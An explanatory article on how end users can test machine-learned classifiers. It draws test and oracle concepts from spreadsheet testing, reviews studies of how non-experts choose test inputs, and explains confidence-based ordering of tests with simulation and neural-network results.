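# How end users can test a machine-learned classifier to find which inputs it handles reliably

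## What it means for a user to test a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are programs that decide whether an incoming message should interrupt someone at work. A learning algorithm typically produces the classifier from examples that people have labelled, and no classifier made this way is right every time. Developers normally look for errors before they release a program, but for many classifiers only the user can say whether a given answer is right. Researchers in end-user testing study how users with no training in software testing or machine learning can find out which inputs a classifier handles reliably.

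Suppose an assistant has sorted 200 messages into four topics (cars, motorcycles, computers and religion) and put 30 of them under the wrong one, with nothing on the screen to show which. The user could find the 30 by reading every message, but that would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. The example comes from a 2011 experiment by Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, reported in *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?*, in which the assistant was right 85% of the time. The researchers had an answer key because each message's author had posted it to a discussion group on one of the topics, but a person sorting their own mail doesn't have one.

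### How a classifier arrives at a label

A classifier works on features, which are measurable properties of an input. For a text message, the features are usually its words. The algorithm learned from a training set of labelled examples, in this case 120 messages, 30 on each topic. Words that appear mostly in the motorcycle examples count towards "motorcycles" when a new message contains them, while a word common to the car and motorcycle examples does little to separate the two topics.

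Most classifiers can also estimate the probability that each possible label is correct. For one message, the assistant might compute 0.55 for motorcycles, 0.35 for cars, 0.06 for computers and 0.04 for religion. The label is then "motorcycles", and the classifier's confidence, its estimate of the probability that this label is correct, is 0.55. The confidence is based on the same features and training set as the label, so both can be wrong at once.

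Many classifiers are now language models that follow plain-language instructions and have no training set for the task. Maddock, Leitner and Wu (2026), in *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models*, describe a system at Google in which a researcher writes a name and a short English description for each category, and the model sorts survey comments into them. Such models still need a human judge. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, replaced the predictors in published language-processing papers with a prompted model. Most of the original predictors had learned from labelled data, and the prompted model matched or beat them on 12 of 46 test sets. It fell short on the other 34, and Šuppa and Kopčan attributed 18 of those shortfalls mainly to a labelling convention that the label's name does not state. In one of these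 test sets, the human annotators also used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups and applied it to 150 posts, while the model applied the label in its literal sense to 85. A person's private categories very likely carry similar unstated conventions, which only that person knows.

### Test case, test, failure and oracle

The vocabulary here follows *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* (Groce, Kulesza and colleagues, 2014), which treats a classifier as a function C that takes an input i and returns a label ℓ. A test case is an input with the label C gave it, written (i, ℓ), or (i, ℓ, p) when the confidence p matters. A test is the user's explicit decision that ℓ is right or wrong for i. A failure is a test in which the user decides that the label is wrong.

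Running the assistant over the 200 messages therefore produces 200 test cases but no tests yet. If the user reads one message and agrees that it concerns cars, that is one test. If the user then rejects the label on the next message, there are two tests and one failure. Other wrong labels in the list do not count as failures until somebody judges them. The results also apply to only one version of the program. Once the classifier has learned from new data, Groce and colleagues treat it as a new program and assume no relationship between the old tests and the new ones.

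An oracle is any person or mechanism that can determine the correct output. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) describes the absence or unreliability of an oracle, known as the oracle problem, as a central difficulty in testing machine-learned components, because people may not readily know the correct output. Here the user is the oracle, so any label the user rejects counts as a failure, even if the label is correct. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) notes the risk that people label inconsistently as their preferences shift. Still, no one is a better oracle than the user for categories that exist only in the user's head.

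Testers of ordinary software often have to invent inputs, but a user testing an email classifier already has hundreds of messages, and each becomes a test case once the classifier labels it. Test selection is the remaining task of deciding which messages the user should judge. The system can suggest them, for example by listing the lowest-confidence labels first (guided testing), or the user can choose them (unguided testing).

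### Why a failure does not point to a fault

Programmers test to find faults. Groce and colleagues quote the standard engineering definition of a fault, "an incorrect step, process, or data definition in a computer program", and most work on testing assumes that a fault has a location in the program where someone can find and fix it. Spreadsheets fit this assumption well. In an example from *Slicing Spreadsheets* (Reichwein, Rothermel and Burnett, 1999), one cell wrongly shows 23. The software highlights the six cells that fed into that value, one of which contains a formula that divides a number by itself. Fixing that formula corrects the value.

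A classifier can mislabel a message even when every line of the learning algorithm is correct. The training set may contain wrong labels, too few examples, or examples unlike the inputs the classifier receives in use. The boundary between two topics may also be too complex for that type of classifier to represent. When a message about a motorcycle is labeled as being about cars, there may be no single line of code or training example that caused the error.

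Groce and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a fault in terms of how the user can repair it. If the user can only supply more labelled examples, the fault is missing or incorrect training data. If the user can tell the program which words matter, the fault may be a word with too little weight. If the user can write rules, such as a list of trusted senders, it may be a missing rule. Their methods look only for failures and leave the choice of repair open. Groce and colleagues also treat all failures as equally harmful. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since a spam filter that hides a job offer does more harm than one that lets an advertisement through.

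### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Developers measure accuracy by running the classifier on labelled examples that they kept out of the training set. The assistant's 85% was measured this way. It shows how many errors to expect but not where they occur, and a user would want to treat the assistant very differently depending on where they occur. Suppose each of the four topics has 50 messages. If the 30 errors are spread evenly, the assistant gets about 85% of each topic right. If they are all in the motorcycle messages, it gets only 20 of those 50 right but makes no errors in the other three topics.

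The figure also depends on whose labels the developers used. Wang and colleagues point out that platform-wide filters miss differences between countries and communities in what people count as toxic. To measure how well personal filters worked for 37 non-programmers, they first had each participant label 100 YouTube comments by hand, which is a lot to ask of anyone outside a study. Maddock and colleagues report the same obstacle in a company, where staff who had sorted comments by hand often questioned the model's accuracy. The only reliable way the team knew to answer them was to build a hand-labelled test set, which used up some of the time the model had saved.

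Conditions change after release as well. A political event can fill a comment section with subjects that did not exist when somebody set up the filter. Many classifiers also keep learning from their users' actions, so the same message may get different labels from one week to the next. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that evaluation before release cannot establish whether later customisation suits a particular user. By then the machine-learning expert has gone, so only the user is there to check.

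### Testing, active learning and debugging

Testing a classifier and active learning both involve asking a person to judge selected inputs, but Groce and colleagues distinguish them by purpose. Active learning aims to produce a better classifier. The learning algorithm starts the process by selecting the unlabelled examples most useful for training and requesting labels for them. A user could answer 20 of these requests without learning where the classifier goes wrong. Testing aims to show the user where the classifier works and where it does not. The user starts the process, and inputs are selected to expose failures.

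The techniques still overlap. Choosing the inputs with the lowest confidence is a common rule in active learning and also a way of finding failures. The 2011 assistant also used the labels its users approved as extra training data. In ten minutes, people labelled 55 messages on average, which raised accuracy by only 3%. In another study, which used messages from the same collection, participants spent ten minutes telling the program which words and phrases went with which label. They entered only about 32 and raised accuracy by 5%.

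That second activity is debugging, the work of repairing the program. According to Kulesza and colleagues, testing helps by showing an instance of the program failing and, after the repair, whether the failure is gone. A user might discover that a mail filter keeps sending friend requests to the spam folder, adjust the words it relies on, and test again to see whether the change worked and whether it broke anything else. Testing also helps users who cannot repair the program, because they then know to check the spam folder for friend requests by hand.

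### The spreadsheet origin

The idea that people without technical training could test systematically comes from spreadsheets. Anyone who enters formulas into a spreadsheet is writing a program, usually without realizing it, and mistakes can be expensive. *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology* (Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues, 2006) cites a cut-and-paste error in a bidding spreadsheet that cost the Transalta Corporation 24 million dollars. Gregg Rothermel, Margaret Burnett and colleagues developed a remedy called "What You See Is What You Test" (WYSIWYT) in the late 1990s and defined it precisely in a 2001 article.

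The method requires very little of the user. When users see that a cell's value is correct, they click a box in its corner to tick it. The software then works out which links between cells the tick validates, and shifts the cells' borders from red towards blue as more links are validated. *Methodology for testing spreadsheets*, a patent on the method by Rothermel, Burnett and Li, explains that it requires so little because many spreadsheet users have no interest in learning about testing, whereas professional programmers can be expected to know something about it and give it priority.

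The definitions for classifiers come almost word for word from this work. Fisher and colleagues define a test case as a pair (I, C), where I is the values in the input cells and C is a cell whose value the user has declared correct. They define a test as the user's "explicit decision" that the value is correct. Groce and colleagues replace the input values with a message and the cell with a label, and they let the user decide that the label is either correct or incorrect.

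Spreadsheet testing and classifier testing differ more in the user's position than in their definitions. Burnett, Sheretov and colleagues write in *Testing Homogeneous Spreadsheet Grids* that a spreadsheet user who notices a wrong value "eventually finds the faulty formula and fixes it". That user often wrote the formula, whereas no human wrote the classifier's rules. A classifier also has no cells with visible links between them, so a system for testing one needs some other way to tell how much of the classifier's behaviour a user's judgement covers.

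### Three requirements for a workable method

Groce and colleagues set three requirements for any method of choosing what the user should judge. One is that the method must not depend on the learning algorithm. Testers of ordinary software often measure their progress by how much of the code their tests have run, but a classifier's code holds only a small part of its logic. The rest is in numbers derived from the training set. A measure adapted to one type of algorithm would probably not suit another, and new algorithms keep appearing.

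The method must also be fast enough to update its suggestions about what to test as the classifier changes. Classifiers usually run inside interactive software, such as a mail program, and may change each time a message comes in.

Above all, the method must find failures with very few tests, at least ten times fewer than in normal software testing, because users have limited patience. Studies of spreadsheet users had suggested that people would judge perhaps fewer than ten test cases, and even scientists who write their own programs seem unwilling to go beyond a few tens. Groce and colleagues take their explanation from the spreadsheet researcher Raymond Panko, who argued that low levels of testing reinforce themselves. People who skip tests avoid tedious work, and when they happen to catch some errors, they conclude that they are good at catching them. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know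 About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, adds that people are proud of the errors they fix and have no idea how many remain. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), an earlier analysis of spreadsheets in company accounts, describes the same cycle in organisations, which never learn their real error rate if they do not test, and so see no reason to test.

The figure of ten is a guess about behaviour, and it may be too low, since participants in the 2011 experiment made about 55 test actions in ten minutes. But they had volunteered for a study, and the researchers had asked them to look for mistakes. Kulesza and colleagues expressly left open whether people would test their own classifiers unprompted. If ten is roughly right, a user who picks ten of the 200 messages at random can expect to see only one or two of the 30 wrong labels, so the choice of messages matters a lot.

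### Calibrated confidence and calibrated trust

A classifier's confidence is calibrated if about nine in ten of the labels it gives with a confidence of 0.9 are right, and likewise at other levels. Groce and colleagues warn that even a highly accurate classifier may not be calibrated. In the worst case, it gives a wrong label with high confidence, which they call a "surprise failure".

A user has calibrated trust when their trust matches how reliable the classifier is, both overall and for each kind of input. Good confidence values from the classifier are neither sufficient nor necessary for this. A mail program may compute excellent confidence values but never display them, leaving its user to trust every label equally. A user who has learned by testing that a program confuses cars with motorcycles can have well-calibrated trust in it even if its confidence values are useless.

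Spreadsheet users give some idea of how misplaced trust can be when nobody tests. Burnett and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were "quite confident" that the spreadsheets they had just built were accurate, but 44% of the spreadsheets had faults, and every participant had made at least one error.

Trust in this sense is a belief, while reliance is acting on the classifier's output. Someone who says they distrust a spam filter but empties the spam folder every week without checking it still relies on the filter.

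## How people choose tests without guidance

People who build their own classifiers tend to mix testing with teaching. They give the program some examples, try it on a new input, and often add that input to the examples if the answer is wrong. Baptiste Caramiaux, Simone Stumpf and Téo Sanchez describe this pattern in *Auditing in Interactive Machine Learning* (2023), a project outline from ISIR, a research institute at Sorbonne University. Adding the input may repair the classifier, but the input no longer shows how well the classifier handles new cases, because if the classifier later gets it right, it may simply have learned the answer.

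Caramiaux and colleagues distinguish between testing to learn how well a classifier does in general and testing to learn which inputs it gets wrong. Ordinary inputs suit the first purpose, while unusual ones are more likely to reveal failures. In 2023 they cited only three earlier works on this kind of testing. *Exploring people's testing strategies in ML-based image classification* (Sanchez, Kalamara and colleagues, 2026) is a six-page conference paper on the subject. Much of the other evidence comes from studies of how non-experts build classifiers, where testing is one step among several.

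### Judging by a score

Some people judge the classifier by its accuracy figure, so they never choose a test input. For *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (2018), Yang, Suh and colleagues interviewed 14 people who had no degree in machine learning or a related field but were building models for their own purposes. They included a botanist, an artist and four software engineers. The researchers also interviewed ten professional consultants and surveyed another 98 non-experts.

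Almost all the non-experts treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of success, and some started using their model once the figure "looked good". None mentioned overfitting, where a model fits its training examples closely but does badly on new inputs. All the non-experts interviewed were sure their model was valid, and they trusted the results more than the consultants did. The consultants set checkpoints during development and, after release, monitored the incoming data and the model's performance for weeks.

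Most of these non-experts had formal training in software engineering, and all but one of the survey respondents could program, so they were better prepared than a typical end user. Many had presumably tested ordinary software before. The evidence is also what people said about their own past projects. It doesn't show what someone does with a spam filter that came with their mail program, where there is usually no accuracy figure.

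A score is also easy to misread. Cinca, Costanza and colleagues (2025), in *What are they not telling me?*, gave twenty volunteers a tutorial on classification and had them build a model that recognises shape gestures. Most were researchers or students, many with doctorates, but none had hands-on machine learning experience. They had trouble with cross-validation, in which the software measures accuracy several times, keeping a different part of the labelled examples out of training each time. Someone who does not understand this procedure cannot tell whether a score of 95% was measured on examples used in training. Some volunteers also believed that machine-learned models are less biased than people, which would give them less reason to check.

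The alternative is to try inputs and watch what happens. Rebecca Fiebrink and colleagues called this "direct evaluation" in their 2011 study of musicians who trained programs to recognise gestures. It can show whether the classifier works where this person will use it, which a general accuracy figure does not. One developer whom Yang and colleagues interviewed had built a program that alerts him to household sounds, such as the ding of a microwave. It worked well only in his own home, which was all he needed.

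### What people think to vary

People learn how a classifier performs only under the conditions they test. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, measured how wide a range of conditions people cover. They recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and had them train an object recogniser with their phones. Just over half had never heard of machine learning or did not know what it does.

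Each participant picked three objects of one type, such as three spice jars, and took 30 photos of each. The recogniser was a neural network that Google had trained on a large photo collection. The software replaced its last layer and trained the new one on the participant's 90 photos. Participants then tested the result with 15 new photos, five of each object. The app specified which object to photograph and showed the recogniser's label for three seconds, without a confidence value. The training instructions were to make a recogniser that works "anywhere, anytime, for anyone", so participants had a reason to test under different conditions.

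The researchers then went through the photos and recorded what each person had varied. The table gives the number of participants out of 100.

| What the participant varied | In the training photos | In the test photos |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the object in the frame | 65 | 57 |
| Viewpoint | 63 | 49 |
| Location | 39 | 21 |
| Lighting | 19 | 6 |
| None of these | 23 | 30 |

People varied their test photos less than their training photos on every property measured. Some of the difference is probably due to there being fewer test photos. A participant counted as varying a property if two photos of the same object differed in it, which is more likely among 30 training photos than among five test photos. Hong and colleagues also suggest that participants may have assumed the recogniser would work in new conditions, may not have imagined using it anywhere else, or may just have wanted to finish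 the task.

Of the 100 participants, 79 tested each object against a single background, so their results did not show how well the recogniser would work in another room. During training, eight participants had changed an object's shape, for example by opening a lid, and four had photographed an object's contents, such as cinnamon powder, but none of them tried anything similar in the tests.

Hong and colleagues point to similar behaviour in two smaller studies by other researchers. Eight blind people who trained object recognisers exaggerated the variation in their training photos but not in their test photos. Five young athletes who built classifiers for physical activities tested them in ways that suggested "high reliability but questionable validity", meaning that the classifiers kept passing tests that were a poor guide to whether they worked.

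Narrow tests may also have persuaded people that there was nothing left to improve. After the first round, the researchers asked participants what they would do differently if they trained the recogniser again. Twenty-two said they would change nothing, and one of them called the recogniser "very robust". These 22 participants' recognisers averaged 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no errors, compared with 0.75 for all participants. But the scores came from the participants' own test photos. Everyone had chosen different objects, so no common set of photos could show whether the 22 recognisers were better or had only been given easier tests.

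The statistical analysis does not settle whether easy tests explained the high scores. If they did, people who varied their tests more should have scored lower. Participants whose photos had more cluttered backgrounds did tend to score lower, but those who photographed different sides of an object during testing tended to score higher. All the recorded features of the photos together explained only about 28% of the differences in score. The study therefore shows that people test narrowly, but not how many failures they missed as a result.

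### What different inputs can reveal

A typical example is an input that clearly belongs to its category. Almost everyone in Hong and colleagues' study tested with photos that showed the product's logo or label, which is the most typical view of a cereal box. Testing with a typical example checks whether the classifier has learned the category at all. A failure matters a great deal because the classifier will receive many similar inputs. If a mail assistant misfiles an ordinary message about changing a motorcycle's oil, the user should expect more such mistakes. A correct answer is weaker evidence, since the classifier may have learned only the easy cases.

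Hard examples, which lie close to the border between two categories, expose more failures per test. Some are hard only for the classifier, such as a photo of a familiar jar in dim light. Others are hard for people too, because the category is vague. For example, it is unclear whether a vegetable smoothie served with fried chicken is healthy food. If the classifier's answer looks odd in this case, the user may have to decide what they mean by "healthy" before they can call it a failure.

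People looking for cases of this second kind seem to search too narrowly. In *Agile Deliberation* (2025), a study of people building image classifiers for subjective concepts, some participants had to find borderline images by typing their own search queries. They tried 7.3 queries on average and often kept to one narrow kind of ambiguity. One participant repeatedly searched for healthy food next to fried food. Such images are difficult for a healthy-food classifier, but so are images of sugary fruit juice or a very large portion of wholesome food. Participants also found the search tiring, rating their effort at 4.67 on average, compared with 3.11 for a version of the system that listed difficult cases for them.

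To make variations on one input, a user changes only one property at a time. If the label changes, that property affected the answer for that input. For example, a user could delete the word "engine" from a message about cars and see whether the assistant still files it under cars. In *How do People Train a Machine?*, Sanchez, Caramiaux and colleagues (2021) had novices train a program to recognise sketches, and found that simple operations on a drawing helped the novices understand how the program behaved.

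The available tools also influence which variations people try. In *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, Mohammadzadeh, Françoise and colleagues (2026) had people look for gender bias in a program that captions images. A tool for masking parts of an image let them test whether a particular object or background changed the caption. A tool for filtering the text of the captions helped them see broader differences in the language the program used for women and men. Someone with only the masking tool could have learned a lot about a few images but missed a pattern across thousands.

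A variation, such as a message with a word missing or a photo with a grey box over part of it, may be unlike any input the classifier will receive in use. A failure on such an input shows what the classifier depends on, but it might never occur in practice.

To follow up a failure, a tester starts from a wrong label and checks how far the problem extends. One of Hong and colleagues' participants noticed that the recogniser had mislabelled the curry, and suspected the black stove in the background because the cumin jar had a black cap. The participant could have tested this by photographing the curry on a pale surface and some other jar on the stove. If the recogniser got the curry right but labelled the other jar cumin, the stove would be the likely cause, and the participant would know to avoid dark backgrounds. The participant instead proposed changing the background in the next round of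 training, which might have fixed the problem but would not have tested whether the stove caused it.

Users sometimes come across a first failure without looking for it. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) argue in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* that formal audits often have major blind spots and that some serious problems surface only once people use a system in everyday life. A wrong label found by accident has one advantage over an invented test, because the input is certainly of a kind the user actually receives.

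### The positive test strategy

People might test so narrowly because of a well-known habit of reasoning called the positive test strategy, in which they check an idea by looking at cases where they expect it to hold. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha described it in 1987, using a puzzle by Peter Wason as their main example. The experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a rule, and the participant has to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three. Many people guess "numbers that go up by two" and propose 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and are told that both sets fit the rule. The actual rule is "any three increasing numbers". Every set that goes up by two fits this rule as well, so people can discover their mistake only by trying a set that doesn't go up by two, such as 1, 2, 3.

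Klayman and Ha thought the strategy could work, depending on how the person's guess relates to the real rule. If that rule had been "even numbers that go up by two", the same person could have discovered the guess was wrong by proposing 3, 5, 7, which fits the guess but breaks the rule.

The same reasoning applies to a classifier. Let H be the set of inputs that a user believes the classifier handles reliably, and R the set it actually handles reliably. A positive test is an input from H. If H includes inputs outside R, the user trusts the classifier too much, and positive tests can show this. If R includes inputs outside H, the user trusts it too little, and only tests outside H can show that. For example, suppose a photo classifier works both in daylight and at night. A user who thinks it works only in daylight, and so never tries it at night, will not discover the mistake.

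Users can also test one category at a time, but the result depends on which messages they check. Suppose 50 of a person's messages are about motorcycles. The assistant files 45 of them correctly, sends the other five elsewhere, and wrongly adds 15 messages about cars to the motorcycle folder. A user who looks up all 50 motorcycle messages will find that 45, or 90%, were filed correctly, but won't see the 15 about cars. A user who opens the folder will find that 45 of its 60 messages, or 75%, belong there, but won't see the five that were sent elsewhere. Both users are checking cases where they expect to find the label "motorcycles".

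The most direct evidence that people test classifiers this way comes from Yang and colleagues, who report that non-experts tend to choose a "white list" of test cases, with examples of the category but no counterexamples. For example, someone building a complaint filter would test it only on complaints, never on a polite question. But Yang and colleagues report this in a single sentence of a design discussion and don't say how many people did it. Elsewhere in the study, a consultant uses the same phrase to describe the examples that clients expect to improve a model. Yang and colleagues propose a tool that would ask users for test cases before training and remind them to include counterexamples.

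Hong and colleagues' results fit the positive test strategy but do not establish that participants used it. The app decided which object came next, so participants could not favour one category, and a photo of one jar was also a counterexample for the other two. Participants were free to choose the conditions, and most chose familiar ones. Calling these positive tests would require knowing what the participants believed. Someone who thought the recogniser worked only on the kitchen counter, and took every photo there, was running positive tests. But if they thought it worked everywhere, any photo would be a positive test, so the strategy could not explain why they stayed in the kitchen, and lack of effort or imagination would be a better explanation.

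Some participants held beliefs that positive tests could not correct. Many assumed the recogniser read the words on the packaging, and one expected it to tell cereals apart by name. A photo of the front of the box will usually get the right label whether the recogniser uses the words, the colours or the picture. The participant would have had to cover the name or photograph the back of the box to separate these possibilities.

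Neither study asked people to predict the label before each test, the simplest way to find out whether they choose inputs they expect the classifier to get right. There is good evidence that people test a narrow range of inputs, but the positive test strategy is so far only a plausible part of the explanation.

### When looking for failures helps

Looking for failures makes sense when the user can act on them, because finding one failure is then more useful than seeing ten correct answers. It also makes sense when a single error would do serious harm, because a test of typical messages would probably miss a rare error.

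Looking for failures works less well for a user who wants to know which labels they can accept without checking. Suppose the owner of the 200-message mailbox suspects that the assistant confuses cars with motorcycles, spends ten tests on messages that mention both, and finds six failures. The owner now knows that such messages need checking. But if computers and religion account for half the mail, the owner has no results for that half. An owner who decides the assistant is useless will waste time reading messages it sorts correctly, but the owner also can't assume that it fails only on vehicles. The failure rate in these tests is also much higher than the assistant's overall rate, because the owner picked messages that were likely to fail. Testing a few ordinary messages from each of the other topics would begin to show where the assistant is reliable.

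Hong and colleagues make a similar distinction for software that people train themselves. They suggest that it should steer users towards test examples that resemble future use if the aim is a personal tool, but that examples that break the model may be more useful for teaching people how machine learning works. They also warn that people encouraged to break the model could end up training it on less realistic examples just to improve its performance. Some participants in *Agile Deliberation* had a related worry, that their changes "might overfit, making things worse in other images".

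## Choosing tests by the classifier's own confidence

A classifier's own confidence can help users look for failures without having to guess where they are. Most classifiers compute a probability for every label, so a program can find the inputs with the least certain labels and suggest that the user check those. Groce and colleagues compare this to asking a program's author which parts of the code are most likely to fail, although here the "author" is also a program.

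### The procedure

The program runs the classifier on every available input and records the probability of the top label, which is the classifier's confidence. It sorts the inputs by confidence and shows the user the lowest first. In the 200-message mailbox, a message labelled "cars" with a confidence of 0.38 comes before one labelled "religion" with 0.55, and a message with 0.99 comes near the end. A user who stops after five messages has judged the five labels with the lowest confidence.

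The method works with any learning algorithm that produces probabilities, and it adds little computation because the classifier has already produced them. If the collection is very large, the program can sort a random sample instead.

### Why low confidence points to the decision boundary

A decision boundary separates the inputs that get one label from those that get another. On the boundary, two labels tie for the highest probability, so adding one word to a message there could determine which label it gets.

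If the top label has probability p, the runner-up has at most the remaining 1 − p, so the top label leads by at least 2p − 1. A message with a confidence of 0.9 has a lead of at least 0.8, so it is well away from any boundary. A message on a boundary has a confidence of 0.5 or less, so sorting from lowest to highest confidence brings such messages towards the front.

Errors tend to occur near boundaries for two reasons. First, the classifier learned its boundary from a limited number of examples, so that boundary rarely matches exactly the one the user would draw. Messages between the two boundaries get the wrong label, and if the classifier's boundary is roughly right, those messages are close to it. Second, some messages, such as one about towing a motorcycle behind a car, use the vocabulary of both topics. A classifier that works from individual words may be unable to determine which topic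 such a message is mainly about.

If the learned boundary is badly misplaced, the classifier makes some errors far from it, with high confidence. A user who tests the least confident predictions first will reach these errors last.

### Three scores for the same prediction

The top probability takes no account of how the other labels share what is left. Suppose the assistant computes these probabilities for two messages, listed from the most likely topic to the least likely:

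| Score | Message A: (0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10) | Message B: (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) | Which to judge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability (lowest first) | 0.40 | 0.40 | Tie |
| Margin between the top two (lowest first) | 0.05 | 0.20 | A |
| Gini score, 1 − Σp² (highest first) | 0.685 | 0.72 | B |

The Gini score is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities differ. For message A it is 1 − (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.0225 + 0.01) = 0.685. For message B it is 1 − (0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.72. The Gini score therefore puts message B first, as does entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory.

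Message A seems to fall between two topics, such as cars and motorcycles. Message B could be a two-line thank-you note that contains almost nothing the classifier can use. If the probabilities are accurate, each label has a 60% chance of being wrong, so the two messages are equally good tests for someone who only wants to count failures. But a failure on message A would suggest that the classifier confuses two particular topics, while a failure on message B would suggest that it has trouble with a whole kind of message.

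When there are only two labels, all these scores produce the same order, because the top probability determines the other one.

### The 2014 simulation

Before recruiting any users, Groce and colleagues tested the confidence ordering in a large simulation. They used three collections of documents that people had already labelled, so a program could take the user's place and check each answer against the original label:

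- 20 Newsgroups, with 11,293 discussion-group messages in 20 categories, some of which overlap heavily.
- Reuters, with 5,485 news stories on eight subjects. This was close to an ideal case, with many examples of each subject.
- Enron, with 3,672 emails that one employee of the energy company had sorted into 25 folders. The smallest folders held about ten emails and the largest more than 1,000.

For each collection, the researchers drew 20 random training sets at each size from 100 to 2,000 documents, in steps of 100. Larger training sets usually produce more accurate classifiers, so this let them test the method on both poor and good classifiers. They trained two kinds of classifier on every set. Naive Bayes combines the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the training examples on either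 side. The three collections and two algorithms made six configurations.

The researchers chose tests from the documents left out of the training set. They used each selection method to pick suites of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 documents, and recorded what share of these tests failed.

Sorting by confidence found a higher share of failures than random choice in all six configurations, and the highest share of any method in five. The exception was naive Bayes on the Enron emails, where sorting by distance from the training data did better. The most striking result came from a support vector machine trained on 2,000 Reuters stories. It mislabelled only 3.5% of its inputs, but 63% of the tests selected by confidence were failures. At that rate, a user who judged 25 stories would find about 16 failures, compared with about one in 25 stories picked at random.

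Accurate classifiers are the hardest to test because their errors are rare. Ordering tests by confidence worked almost as well on them as on poor classifiers. Suite size made little difference, although the share of failures fell slightly as suites grew, which is expected if the tests most likely to fail come first.

A high failure rate would be less impressive if many of the failures came from the same mistake. To check, Groce and colleagues repeated the simulation but kept only the highest-ranked document from each set of similar ones. The share of failures fell moderately at worst, and in some cases rose a little.

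The simulation covered only text classification and two learning algorithms, so it could not show whether the method works for photos or neural networks. Unlike real users, the simulated user never got tired and always agreed with the original label, so the 63% figure measures how good the list was, not how many failures a person would notice while reading it.

### Orderings that imitate intuition

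Groce and colleagues also simulated two strategies that they thought people might find natural. The first was to test typical examples. The program grouped the documents by their true label, averaged the content of each group and selected the documents nearest to that average, taking more from larger groups. The second was to test documents with the most informative words. The program found the 20 words that revealed most about a document's label and selected the documents that contained the most of them.

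Neither strategy usually did better than random choice, and sometimes they did significantly worse. A typical motorcycle message, or one full of words that appear only in motorcycle messages, is the kind that even a poor classifier gets right.

The simulation had no people in it, so these were guesses about what people do. But the guess about typical examples fits Hong and colleagues' study, in which almost all participants used photos of logos and labels as tests. Someone who tests this way may well find fewer failures than someone who picks inputs at random.

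### Neural networks

Research on choosing tests for neural networks has mostly been aimed at engineers, who have thousands of unlabelled inputs and have to pay people to label them. It usually scores an ordering by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which is higher when errors come earlier in the list. For N inputs with M errors at positions t₁ to t_M, the formula is

APFD = 1 − (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_M) / (NM) + 1/(2N).

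A random order scores 50% on average. A perfect order scores less than 100%, because the errors take up places even when they all come first. For the mailbox, a perfect order would put the 30 errors in the first 30 of the 200 places and score 92.5%.

Early methods adapted code coverage from ordinary software testing, favouring inputs that activated many of the network's internal units. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed sorting inputs by the Gini score instead, which found errors sooner and ran faster. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the comparison with new code and 100 separately trained networks for each task. They confirmed that the Gini score beat coverage, which often did no better than random order, but simpler scores worked just as well. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small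 colour photos in ten categories, the Gini score reached 70.9%, the top probability 70.8%, the margin 70.6% and entropy 71.0%. On film reviews with only two labels, all four had the same result because they always rank inputs in the same order when there are two labels.

*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 existing methods on four image collections and two text collections. Across all the collections, more elaborate methods had no consistent advantage over the top probability, margin, entropy and Gini scores, even though they generally needed more information and computing power. On AGNews, a text collection of news items on four topics, the network labelled 93.45% of the items correctly. Ordering the items by any of the four scores reached about 85%, where a perfect order would have reached 96.7%.

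Li and colleagues' own method came first in 14 of 18 comparisons and second in the other four. It combines how close an input is to a boundary between labels with how unusual the input is among the training examples of the label the classifier gave it. On unaltered inputs, the improvement over using the top probability was often small, such as 86.3% against 85.1% on AGNews. The method also needs the training examples and the network's internal values, which the maker of a mail program might have but its user does not.

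The advantage was larger on images that someone had deliberately altered to fool the network. On a collection of clothing photos, half ordinary and half altered, the top probability scored 51.6%, little better than random order, while the combined method scored 66.8%. Some of the drop from ordinary photos comes from the measure itself, because even a perfect order scores lower when there are more errors. But the combined method's higher score on the same collection shows that a better order was possible. Most people's photos have not been altered this way, but people who send spam do try to get past the filter.

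There are two reasons to read these comparisons cautiously. First, in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) checked 30 studies from leading software engineering venues for ten common weaknesses in experimental design, and found that every study had dealt inadequately with at least three. Differences of a point or less between methods therefore mean little. Second, APFD scores the whole list, but a user may look at only the first ten inputs. Li and colleagues did measure results for limited numbers of tests, but the smallest was 1% of each collection, which for AGNews is 76 news items.

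### Finding what an update has broken

Sorting by confidence is less useful for checking whether an update has introduced errors, a check that matters for programs that keep learning from their users. In *RiskBlend*, Srinivasan and Raphael (2026) looked for inputs that a classifier labelled correctly before retraining and incorrectly afterwards. They used four tabular datasets, such as records of bank customers and hospital patients, and five kinds of classifier, including naive Bayes.

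Their method uses several signs of trouble, such as how far an input's probabilities moved between the two versions and whether it resembles inputs already known to have gone wrong. It had the highest average score in all 80 combinations of data, classifier and type of update, beating the best alternative by up to 32 percentage points. Choosing tests by confidence came close only for linear classifiers on data with many categories, few of which appear in any one record.

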